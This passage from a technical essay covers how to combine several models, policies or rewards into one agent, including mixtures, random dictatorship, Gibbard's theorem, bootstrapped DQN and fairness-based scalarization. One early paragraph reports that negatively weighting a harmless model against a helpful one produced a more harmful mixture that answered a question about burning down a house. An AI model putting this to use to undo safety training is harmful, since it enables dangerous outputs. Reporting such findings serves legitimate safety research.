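Both mixtures scored higher on reasoning than any member, but the equal-weight mixture scored lower on coding than all three. Shi and colleagues report gains of 7.9% to 33.3% for the last row, but only relative to the coding model. The other two members scored higher on math than that mixture. The derivation doesn't strictly cover this test, because models of different sizes cannot have started from the same reference model.

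The weights can also be negative, as long as they add up to 1. Shi and colleagues gave a helpful model a weight of 5 and a harmless model a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 for the helpful model alone to −14.88 for the mixture, which answered a question about burning down a house. A model trained to be harmless can therefore be used to make another model more harmful without further training.

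Liu and colleagues mixed a fine-tuned model with its reference model, using weights λ and 1 − λ. In theory, this has the same effect as changing the penalty from β to β/λ. The mixtures behaved much like models retrained with the new penalty, so the token-by-token approximation can be good, at least with a single reward. When λ was 10, which gives the reference model a weight of −9, the text began to lose coherence. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixture to diffusion models, which build an output by removing noise in many small steps. It also has to mix at each step, and it worked best with λ between 0 and 1.

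Token-by-token mixing is still used. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) builds on Liu and colleagues' approximation. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses Shi and colleagues' method to assemble small sets of models for users with different priorities. It rescales every reward to run from 0 to 1 and keeps that scale fixed, so the weights don't depend on which options are available. *Merge and Guide* (2025) adds value models, which can supply some of the missing information about how a partial response will turn out.

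Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the difference between the two kinds of mixture. They gave the small language model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions under both mixtures. The token-by-token mixture gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", who was both a physicist and an author. They then compared the scores with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-response mixture and 0.09 for the token-by-token one. The comparison used only this pair of prompts, chosen as an illustration.

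Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, generates many partial responses in parallel. It weights each one to correct for the difference between the two mixtures, then drops responses with low weights and copies those with high weights. With enough parallel responses, the samples come arbitrarily close to the whole-response mixture. In text-generation tasks where all the members had the same goal, products consistently beat averaged probabilities, and using more parallel responses sometimes improved the results further.

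## Sampling one member per episode as random dictatorship

An agent can draw one member at the start of each episode (one run of the task from start to finish) and follow that member's policy until the end, instead of blending its members' outputs at every step. It draws member i with probability wᵢ. Voting theorists call the matching voting rule random dictatorship or random ballot.

The agent's behavior depends on how long it keeps to its draw. Suppose that member 1 always goes right, member 2 always goes left, and a goal lies five steps to the right. If both members are equally likely to be drawn, an agent that draws once per episode reaches the goal in five steps half the time. An agent that redraws at every step has to draw member 1 five times in a row to get there as quickly, which has a probability of 1/32. Redrawing at every step is the same as following the linear pool of the members'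 policies.

Drawing once per episode also makes the members' optimal Q-values correct, since the drawn member chooses every later action. In the example where summing two members' Q-values made the agent wait forever, the agent now goes straight to the drawn member's exit, so each member gets its reward half the time. The rule also doesn't need a common unit, because it never compares one member's values with another's.

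### Average returns and the equivalent policy

Write J(π) for the return vector of policy π. The agent follows πᵢ with probability wᵢ, so its expected return vector is the weighted average of the members' vectors:

J = Σᵢ wᵢJ(πᵢ)

Occupancy measures average in the same way. If dᵢ(s) is the discounted frequency with which member i's policy visits state s, then

d(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s)

Dividing by the total frequency of s gives a single policy that has this occupancy measure and does not need to remember any draw:

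π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ(s)

This policy weights each member by how often that member visits the state, whereas the plain average uses the same weights in every state. At the start of the corridor, both members are equally likely to be in control, so the policy goes right half the time. One step to the right, only member 1 could have brought the agent there, so the policy keeps going right. It reaches the goal in five steps half the time, just as drawing one member per episode does.

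The two methods have equal expected returns, but single episodes can turn out very differently. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and each button gives a reward of 1 to a different member. Without discounting, a draw at the start gives returns of (10, 0) or (0, 10). The equivalent policy presses each button with probability 1/2 at every step, so both members usually get close to 5.

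### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn voters' rankings into probabilities for the options. With three or more options, only random dictatorships meet all of these conditions:

1. Every voter ranks the options without ties, and the rule can handle any combination of rankings.
2. The probabilities depend only on the rankings.
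3. The rule is strategy-proof: no voter can raise its expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit and whatever utilities lie behind its true ranking.
4. The rule is efficient: it never elects an option if every voter prefers some other one.

Each voter's chance of being drawn must not depend on the ballots, but the chances need not be equal. The rule treats all voters alike only if the chances are equal.

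*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) restates the more general result behind the theorem. Every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over "unilateral" rules, in which only one voter affects the outcome, and "duple" rules, which always elect one of two fixed options. Efficiency excludes the duple rules, because everyone might prefer a third option. It also excludes any unilateral rule that can reject its voter's favorite, because everyone else might share that favorite. The agent's only remaining option is to draw a voter at random and do what that voter likes best.

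No member gains by misreporting its favorite. The report has an effect only if the agent draws that member, and then a false report replaces the member's favorite with something it ranks lower.

Plurality voting lacks this property. In the table of five members and four actions, action a wins with two votes and is worth 0 to member 3. If member 3 voted for d instead of its favorite, b, then a and d would tie, and a random tie-break would be worth 2 to it on average. Under random dictatorship with equal chances, the same false vote lowers member 3's average value by 0.2, because member 3 is drawn with probability 1/5 and then gets d, worth 4, instead of b, worth 5.

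Reducing the role of chance does not help much. Salvador Barbera proved that a rule that respects unanimity and does not leave "too much" to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial (*The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, 1977).

Restricting the possible rankings helps more. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, found more attractive strategy-proof rules for cases where there is always an option that beats every other in a two-way vote. This condition would hold for an odd number of members that rank speeds by distance from their favorite speed.

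The assumption of no ties may not hold for trained agents. A member that cares only about the battery may value hundreds of policies equally, and if the agent picks one of them arbitrarily, it may harm the other members without benefiting this one. The agent could draw a second member to break the tie. But according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no extension of the equal-chance rule to rankings with ties is both strategy-proof and efficient, when efficiency also applies to lotteries.

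When Gibbard's theorem is applied to a committee, the options should be whole policies. If the agent draws a new member at every step, a member may gain by proposing an action it would not choose if it had sole control. For example, it may do better to propose a longer route than a shortcut across a narrow bridge, because another member might be steering halfway across.

### Why the lottery is rarely coherent

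A coherent agent randomizes between actions only if they are equally good, and the same holds for whole policies. Drawing a member's policy at random therefore maximizes a utility function only if every policy the agent might draw also maximizes it.

Now add a third button that pays 0.6 to each member:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always button 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Always button 2 | 0 | 10 |
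| One member per episode, on average | 5 | 5 |
| Always button 3 | 6 | 6 |

Button 3 is neither member's favorite, so the agent never presses it. With weights v₁ and v₂ on the members' utilities, the lottery is worth 5(v₁ + v₂) and button 3 is worth 6(v₁ + v₂), so button 3 is better for any positive weights.

Without button 3, the lottery maximizes the unweighted sum, because every outcome totals 10. But this depends on the exact payoffs. If button 1 paid 1.1 per press, an agent that maximized the sum would always press it, while the random dictatorship would still favor each member half the time.

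The lottery also fails the unanimity check, even though random dictatorship is efficient in the sense used in Gibbard's theorem, which concerns the option finally chosen. Once a member has been drawn, it prefers its 10 to a 6, so no other option is better for both members. Before the draw, however, both would rather have a certain 6 than an even chance of 10. The loss grows with the size of the committee. If ten members each had a button of their own, each would expect only 1 from the lottery, while a button that paid everyone 6 would still be available.

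Within one episode, the agent is as coherent as the member it draws, so it passes the menu, lottery and plan checks if that member does. The inconsistency appears across episodes. If an episode's effects last into later ones, members may also undo one another's work, as when one pays to move the furniture left and the next pays to move it back.

### Fairness by lot

The best-known defense of lotteries comes from the economist Peter Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equal need. Giving it to either patient or flipping a coin produces the same total utility, so a weighted sum with equal weights ranks all three options equally. Diamond objected that the coin flip is better because it gives both patients a chance.

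Defenders of Harsanyi reply that the coin adds nothing to the result. If it lands heads, patient 1 gets the kidney and patient 2 does not, just as if the hospital had chosen patient 1 directly. Tails gives an equally good result. A procedure whose possible results are all equally good cannot be better than those results. Preferring the flip also fails the lottery check, and it may fail the plan check, because once the coin has landed on patient 1, a hospital that prefers flipping to giving patient 1 the kidney has a reason to flip again.

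Diamond's supporters can answer that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over. This makes the preference coherent, but only by counting the procedure as part of the outcome. They can also give up the weighted sum. For example, if a kidney is worth 1 and no kidney is worth 0, the Nash product of expected utilities is 0.25 for the coin flip and 0 for either direct choice.

For trained agents, Diamond's argument supports drawing lots over always following the same member, but not over pressing button 3, which is just as equal and better for both members. If the same task repeats, the members can also take turns. In 100 fair draws, one of two members could easily get 55 turns and the other 45, whereas alternating gives each exactly 50 with the same average return.

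### Bootstrapped DQN

If the members share a reward, no member loses out from the draw, and its purpose is exploration. The idea comes from Thompson sampling (1933). *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes the reinforcement-learning version, in which the agent draws one policy per episode, with probability equal to the chance that the policy is optimal given the data so far. The weights in this lottery represent beliefs about which policy is optimal, not fair shares.

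Here too, each draw has to last for more than one step. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) considers an agent in the middle of a corridor that knows everything except which end has a reward. If it draws once per episode, it walks to one end and learns where the reward is in that episode. If it redraws at every step, it moves at random until it reaches an end, and each extra step of distance doubles the expected number of episodes needed to get there. In tasks without episodes, the designer has to decide how long a draw lasts. The agent in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps each draw for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead.

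Computing the exact probability that a policy is optimal is infeasible for large neural networks. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (2015) therefore proposed a way to explore like Thompson sampling without computing these probabilities. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, developed the idea into an algorithm for deep Q-learning:

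1. Build a network with K separate outputs, or heads, each with its own random starting weights and its own Q-values.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one head at random, with equal chances.
3. Take that head's greedy action at every step until the episode ends.
4. Store the experience in a shared memory, with a record of which heads may learn from it.
5. Train each head on its share of the data, using its own estimates of future reward.

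The K heads stand in for K draws from the agent's beliefs. Chourasia and Singla matched this method with a random ballot, drawn once per episode instead of once per decision.

Osband and colleagues tested the algorithm on chains of states with a small reward near the start and a much larger one at the far end. Of the methods they compared, only bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains. Redrawing a head at every step and taking a majority vote of the heads both failed. Suppose one head in ten assigns a high value to the far end. It loses a vote 9 to 1, but with one draw per episode it controls a tenth of the episodes, and the agent can explore the far end in those. For methods that do not explore in this sustained way, Osband and colleagues also give a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average for a chain of N states, which is over a million for 31 states.

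On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN, though its peak performance was roughly similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, it reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. However, bootstrapped DQN did not properly learn from this success.

The heads may not be good samples from the agent's beliefs. In the Atari experiments, every head learned from all the data, so the heads differed mainly because of their random starting weights, and nothing guarantees that these differences match the agent's real uncertainty. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* notes that it is not yet clear when such approximations work well, and *Quantile of Means* (2026) says the theory of why ensembles explore was still largely open before its own contribution.

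*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) explains how the approximation can fail when rewards are rare. If no head has ever seen a reward, the heads' estimates tend to become alike even for states they have not visited, so the choice of head hardly affects what the agent does. A known remedy adds a fixed random network to each head, but this requires more computation. Vashishtha instead uses one network and mixes invented experiences into the real data, with random weights. Each new weighting gives a new Q-function, which the agent follows for a whole episode. Vashishtha reports that this method solved an exploration test with about 10¹⁵ possible paths and did at least as well as ensembles.

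Even exact Thompson sampling can miss a useful action because that action is not the best under any sample, just as the random dictatorship missed button 3. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, one of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra action gives at most 1/2, but the size of its reward identifies the best action. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action because it cannot be the best one. With 100 ordinary actions, Thompson sampling needs about 50 attempts on average to find the best one, while an agent that tried the extra action first would find it on the second attempt.

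### The cost of diversity

Members that explore for one another also have to learn from one another's experience. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) measured how much this lowers performance. They trained ten separate networks with bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games. Each network generated a tenth of the data and learned from all of it. They then tested the ensemble both by drawing one member per episode, as in training, and by majority vote.

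When a single member acted in each episode, the ensemble did worse than an ordinary single agent in most of the games, although that agent had the same amount of data and network size as each member. A similar ensemble did worse in three of four simulated robot tasks. At test time, voting among the members in the games and averaging their actions in the robot tasks often made up for the loss. In most games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its members did not beat that agent individually. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in those games came from voting rather than from better exploration.

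To find the cause, they trained pairs of agents on identical data, with one agent controlling 90% of the episodes and the other 10%. The 10% agent ended up clearly worse, trailing its partner by about as much as the ensemble's members had trailed the single agent. Since both agents learned from the same data, the gap must come from learning mostly from another agent's choices. An agent that overestimates the value of an action needs to try it to correct the error, and an agent that is rarely in control can seldom do so.

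The ensemble's members still did better than the agent with 10% control, which suggests that their more varied data helped. Making the members more alike, through smaller ensembles or shared network layers, improved them individually but reduced the gain from voting. Lin and colleagues had more success training each member to predict the other members' Q-values as a side task. In one robot task, this cut the members' shortfall from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. Combined with voting or averaging at test time, it gave the best results in both domains. For members with a shared reward, drawing one per episode is mainly useful for gathering experience, and a vote is often the better way to use what they have learned.

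Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, found a related cost in systems that run thousands of simulations at once. There, several "follower" policies gather data for one leader. The leader weights each follower's action by how much more or less likely it would have been to take that action itself. With normalized weights w̃ᵢ, the data are worth about as much as this number of the leader's own samples:

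effective sample size = 1 / Σᵢ w̃ᵢ²

If one of 100 samples has half the total weight and the rest share the other half equally, the effective sample size is only about 4. The weights become more uneven as the policies diverge. Shitanda and colleagues therefore penalize followers for moving too far from the leader, measured by KL divergence, and reward them for remaining distinguishable from one another. Across several robot tasks, their method learned faster and reached higher final scores than earlier methods, including one that did not constrain the followers.

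## Linear and nonlinear scalarization of several rewards

An engineer who knows every member's reward function can combine the rewards first and then train one agent on the result. The agent receives a vector of rewards at each step, one per member, and each policy has a vector of expected returns J. A scalarization function u turns J into a single number to maximize. One agent makes every decision, so its forecasts don't assume that another member will take over.

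*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes three situations in which it helps to keep the rewards separate during training. The exchange rate between them may change later, as when pollution credits trade at a new price every day. The users may be unable to state an exchange rate but able to choose among finished policies. Or the users may know exactly what they want, but the function u that combines the rewards is nonlinear and standard learning methods no longer apply.

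### What weights cannot select

If u is a weighted sum with fixed positive weights, the agent maximizes an ordinary reward, which is the same weighted sum of the members' rewards. Such an agent passes all four coherence checks, and standard methods can train it. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

But weights cannot select every reasonable policy. Suppose an agent makes one irreversible choice among three policies, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to two members. With weights w and 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no value of w selects the third. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the line between the other two points, and a weighted sum only selects points on the outer edge of the convex hull. If the third policy were worth (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

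Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a site with two minerals because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the site has too little of each mineral, no set of prices makes it the most profitable one. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery company whose agent neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the reward for those locations, the agent starts neglecting others. The same thing happens in the three-policy example when w passes 0.5 and the agent switches from (10, 0) straight to (0, 10).

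An agent that picks one of the first two policies with equal probability gives each member an expected return of 5, which is better than 4. If only expected returns matter and lotteries are acceptable, nothing is lost by excluding (4, 4). Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009) studied the advantages of such mixtures in *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*. Random dictatorship is a special case in which every policy in the mixture is some member's favorite.

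### Averaging first or scoring first

With a nonlinear u, the designer has to decide whether to average over episodes before or after applying it. If G is the vector of returns from a single episode, the two criteria are

- scalarized expected return: u(E[G])
- expected scalarized return: E[u(G)]

The first averages the episodes and then scores the average. The second scores each episode and then averages the scores. They agree when u is linear, but if u is the product of the two members' returns, they disagree about the lottery:

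| | Expected returns | Product of expected returns | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Even lottery over 1 and 2 | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |

Averaging first selects the lottery, and scoring first selects (4, 4).

With this u, averaging first is the Nash product with a disagreement value of 0, so it fails the lottery check, as the Nash product did for the couple choosing where to live. It ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0), with scores of 16 and 0. If each option is mixed with a 50% chance of getting (0, 10) instead, the averages become (2, 7) and (5, 5), which score 14 and 25, so the ranking reverses.

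Scoring first means giving each whole episode one number and maximizing the average of those numbers, as expected utility theory requires. This method passes the lottery check, and it also passes the plan check if the agent remembers what it has earned. But it fails the unanimity check here, as Harsanyi's theorem predicts, because both members expect 5 from the lottery and only 4 from policy 3.

The unanimity failure depends on the assumption that each member's utility equals its return. If utility is instead the square root of return, the lottery gives each member an expected utility of 1.58 and policy 3 gives each 2, so both prefer policy 3. An agent that maximizes E[√G₁ + √G₂] is then an ordinary utilitarian. Scoring first can therefore respect unanimity if u is the sum of the members' actual utilities.

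The exact form of u also matters when the designer scores first. The product and its square root rank all policies identically if the designer averages first, but they can disagree if the designer scores first. For example, the expected product favors a coin flip between (1, 1) and (6, 6) over a certain (4, 4), by 18.5 to 16, although each member expects only 3.5 from the coin flip. The expected square root of the product favors (4, 4), by 4 to 3.5.

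### Why the Bellman equation fails

Standard methods such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the states that follow. The equation lets an agent choose its next action without considering the rewards it has already received or what it would have done in other situations. Past rewards become relevant when scoring comes before averaging, while the reverse order makes the other situations relevant.

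*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a nonlinear u does not distribute over the sum of immediate and future returns. For example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have a product of 0, but their sum, (3, 3), has a product of 9. The best action therefore depends on the rewards already earned. If the agent in the three-policy example had already earned (3, 0), its final totals would be (13, 0), (3, 10) or (7, 4), with products of 0, 30 and 28, so it should now choose policy 2.

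Fan and colleagues give an example of how much an agent can lose by forgetting past rewards. One of n members, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state whoever received it, and must give 1 to every member except one of its choice. An agent that remembers can leave out the member that already has its reward, so everyone ends with 1. An agent that forgets picks the right member with probability at most 1/n, and otherwise someone ends with nothing, which makes the geometric mean of the returns 0. The best expected geometric mean is therefore 1 with memory and 1/n without it.

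The remedy is to add the running totals to the state. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, then give the agent the change in u at each step as its reward:

new reward = u(total so far + current reward vector) − u(total so far)

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final score, apart from a constant. The agent then maximizes a single reward in the ordinary way, but with many more states. If each of two totals can take 101 values, the number of states can grow by a factor of 10,201. An agent that learns from recorded data needs examples that cover the different totals as well as the original states.

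Memory does not solve the problem when the designer averages first. The even lottery is good only because the agent takes policies 1 and 2 in half of the episodes each, so the value of choosing one depends on how often the agent chooses the other. Near expected returns of (5, 5), one more unit for either member adds about 5 to the product. A linear agent with weights of 5 for both members would value policies 1 and 2 at 50 and policy 3 at 40. It would correctly reject policy 3, but nothing would make it choose the other two equally often. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives an example in which random transitions can likewise prevent value-based methods from finding the best policy.

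Optimizing over occupancy measures avoids this difficulty because expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Maximizing a concave u over all possible occupancy measures is therefore a convex optimization problem, so every local optimum is global. *FairDICE* (2025) solves this problem from recorded data. When u is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, the problem resembles the Eisenberg–Gale program, which economists use to compute fair and efficient market equilibria.

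Learning from samples adds a bias. If a member's true expected return is 4 but the estimates are 0 and 8 equally often, the square roots of the estimates average 1.41 instead of 2. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) controls this bias for policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. It proves that reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

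### From the sum to the worst-off member

Many fairness criteria belong to a single family, which *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, restates. It adds up the following score over the members:

f(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log x if α = 1

At α = 0 this is the plain sum. At α = 1 it ranks returns by their product, known as Nash welfare, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin, which counts only the worst-off member. In the three-policy example, averaging returns before scoring them ranks the lottery above (4, 4) at every α, because the lottery has higher expected returns for both members. Scoring before averaging switches to ranking (4, 4) higher once α passes about 0.24.

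Maximin is also connected to weighted sums, because the lowest return in a vector equals its smallest weighted average over all nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A designer who averages first can therefore search for the weights that make the best achievable weighted average as low as possible. In the example, these are equal weights, and the best average is 5. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) alternates between adjusting the weights and updating the soft values of an agent with an entropy bonus. The bonus helps because policies 1 and 2 tie at equal weights. A softmax agent chooses them equally often, whereas a greedy agent might always choose the same one. In tests that included traffic signal control, the method achieved better worst-case returns than its baselines.

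Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalized Gini function, a weighted sum that gives the lowest returns the largest weights and includes maximin as a special case. They report that the fair policies always lie in the convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. This can hold only if the set includes lotteries, because among the three deterministic policies here, maximin picks (4, 4), which no positive weights select. They also find that remembering past rewards and choosing at random both improve fairness.

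### Learning to maximize Nash welfare

Fan and colleagues score first, using the geometric mean of the returns. They proved that finding the best policy is APX-hard, so even approximating it beyond some fixed accuracy is NP-hard. Their proof turns the division of indivisible goods into a reinforcement-learning problem in which each state presents one item and each action gives it to one member.

Suppose two members both value five items at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The best division gives one member the two items worth 3 and the other member the rest, so each gets 6. Finding the best division becomes difficult with more items, because 50 items can be divided in about 10¹⁵ ways. Averaging first avoids the search in this example, because flipping a coin for each item gives each member an expected total of 6.

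Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, looks for good policies without guaranteeing the best one. It stores a vector of estimated future returns for each action. It then takes the action with the highest welfare after adding the returns already earned in the episode:

a = argmax W(r_acc + γᶜQ(s,a′)) over all actions a′

Here W is the welfare function, r_acc is the discounted reward so far and c is the number of steps taken. The agent uses r_acc when it chooses an action, but when it updates its Q-vectors, it assumes that it will choose later actions without r_acc. The Q-vectors therefore predict the returns of an agent that ignores past rewards. Fan and colleagues describe them as estimates of a lower bound on what is achievable.

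The proof that these vectors converge also has a gap. It requires every update to bring any two tables of Q-vectors closer together, but a near tie can push them apart. Suppose that for two actions in the next state, one table contains (9.01, 1) and (1, 9), while the other contains (9, 1) and (1, 9.01). The tables differ by only 0.01, but the first table's update uses (9.01, 1) and the second's uses (1, 9.01), which differ by about 8.

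Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-Learning in two grid worlds, with 50 runs per method. In one, a taxi carries passengers between several pairs of locations, and each pair has its own reward. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The best linear weights they found gave the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi concentrated on the easiest trips. Switching between single-reward policies at a carefully tuned interval did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning. Using the same Q-vectors without tracking past rewards did worse on both measures.

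In the other world, an agent collects gold, gems and swords. With equal rewards, the linear agent tended to neglect swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems. The Nash agent kept roughly the same balance in both cases, as expected from its scale invariance. Its main practical weakness was that it learned more slowly as the number of rewards grew.

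### When one reward can replace several

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out when a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can replace a vector of rewards. They require the new reward to rank all policies in the same order as the designer's criterion. Matching only the best policy would be too weak a requirement, since every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. Training also rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

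Their theorem covers criteria that rank policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. If any ordinary reward reproduces the ranking in a given environment, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards:

R(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(s,a)

This resembles Harsanyi's theorem but covers only the lotteries that policies can produce in that environment. The weights can be negative because the theorem does not assume unanimity.

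Maximin meets the condition only if one member has the lowest return under every policy, and then that member's reward is enough. Strict priority, which maximizes member 1's return and uses member 2's only to break ties, fails the condition whenever the two rewards differ in a nontrivial way and are not exact opposites. A rule that maximizes member 2's return once member 1's reaches a threshold usually fails too.

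In the lottery example, the product of expected returns ranks the lottery strictly first. No ordinary reward can do this, because an ordinary reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a lottery can at best tie. Skalse and Abate suggest a different intuition, that a maximin agent may need to remember how much each member has received. This fits scoring first better, because if the designer averages first, a policy that randomizes in each state can match the expected returns of any policy with memory.

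A second theorem concerns a single reward and an agent that dislikes risk. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no new reward can have a return equal to the logarithm of the old return for every possible sequence of states and actions when the discount factor is at least 0.5. The same holds for the other common risk-averse functions. Such a reward can exist in an environment shaped like a tree, where each state can be reached in only one way and therefore records its own history. Adding running totals to the state works for a similar reason.

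The expected product is therefore coherent without being an ordinary reward on the original states. Bowling and colleagues identify the extra axiom that it violates. For a step t and two continuations A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B
- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A

Let t earn (10, 0), A earn (0, 10) and B earn nothing. The first lottery has an expected product of 100/(1 + γ) and the second has 0, so the agent is not indifferent at any discount factor.

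Vectors of rewards can also express tasks that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable single reward and gives efficient algorithms for detecting such tasks. For example, suppose an agent always visits two rooms and may go left in both or right in both, but must not mix directions. If a single reward makes both permitted policies optimal, then both directions are optimal in each room, so the forbidden policies are optimal too.

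Two rewards with thresholds solve the problem. Let the first reward be 1 for going left in room 1, −1 for going left in room 2, and 0 for going right, and let the second be its negative. Without discounting, both permitted policies earn 0 on each reward. Each forbidden policy earns −1 on one of them, so requiring at least 0 on both excludes the forbidden policies and no others. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of rewards can characterize it.

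### Fairness over one episode or many

Supporters of nonlinear criteria object that a sum, though coherent, can leave a member with nothing. With equal weights, rewards of (10, 0) to two members score higher than (4, 4). Fan and colleagues favor criteria that satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which it is an improvement to move some reward from a better-off member to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Such a transfer does not change a plain sum.

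Researchers disagree about whether to apply the welfare function before or after averaging returns over episodes. Fan and colleagues apply it first because averaging first can make a policy look fair even when every episode is unfair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that applying it first cannot guarantee fairness and that the designer should instead optimize the welfare of expected returns.

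Kim and colleagues compared the two in a version of the taxi world with two groups of passengers. Over 100 episodes, the agent that scored first served both groups in every episode. The agent that averaged first served only one group per episode, chosen at random. In a separate maze test, averaging first gave higher expected returns but much more variation between episodes.

Which behavior is better depends on how the members experience the results. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) justifies scoring first with the example of a patient who undergoes a treatment once and so cares about that outcome. Roijers and colleagues, quoted in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), recommend averaging first when the policy runs many times and returns accumulate across episodes.

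But if returns accumulate, the designer can score the totals for the whole series of episodes. Over two episodes of the three-policy example, choosing (4, 4) twice gives a product of 64, while two independent draws between policies 1 and 2 give 50 on average. Over three episodes, the draws average 150 and (4, 4) gives 144, and the gap grows with more episodes. Alternating between policies 1 and 2 is better still, with a guaranteed product of 100 after two episodes. A coherent agent can therefore get most of the benefit of averaging first, if its utility covers the whole series and it remembers which policy comes next.

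*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that one problem may need several timescales at once. In its example, an employer assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for a month. A large dose in one day is harmful, and so is a large total over a month or longer. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker receives 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, below the daily harm curve's midpoint of 25. Over 30 days that adds up to 525, well above the monthly midpoint of 400. Giving the next most skilled worker a turn would reduce that total but expose the replacement to 28 units in one day.

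One utility function can cover both daily and monthly harm if the state includes each worker's running total. To represent chronic exposure, Mertens and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the expected monthly dose, which makes the objective fail the lottery check again. An employer could avoid this by extending the utility function and the running totals to cover the years over which chronic harm builds up.

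## Members with different discount rates or different beliefs

A weighted sum with fixed weights passes the plan check only if all the members use the same discount factor and the same probabilities. If either differs, the combined agent can abandon its plan even when nothing unexpected happens, although each member alone would have kept to its own plan.

### A plan that reverses

Suppose that two equally weighted members value the same rewards, but member 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and member 2 has one of 0.9. The agent can take 10 now or wait one step for 14. It can also plan for the same choice one step ahead:

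| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 in one step | 7 | 12.6 | 19.6 |
| 10 in one step | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 14 in two steps | 3.5 | 11.34 | 14.84 |

The agent plans to wait for the reward of 14, but when the time comes it takes the reward of 10. The members' preferences don't change, since member 1 always prefers the 10 and member 2 always prefers the 14. At the moment of choice, waiting lowers member 1's discounted value by 3 and raises member 2's by 2.6. One step earlier, the loss is only 1.5 and the gain is 2.34, because member 1 discounts the future more steeply.

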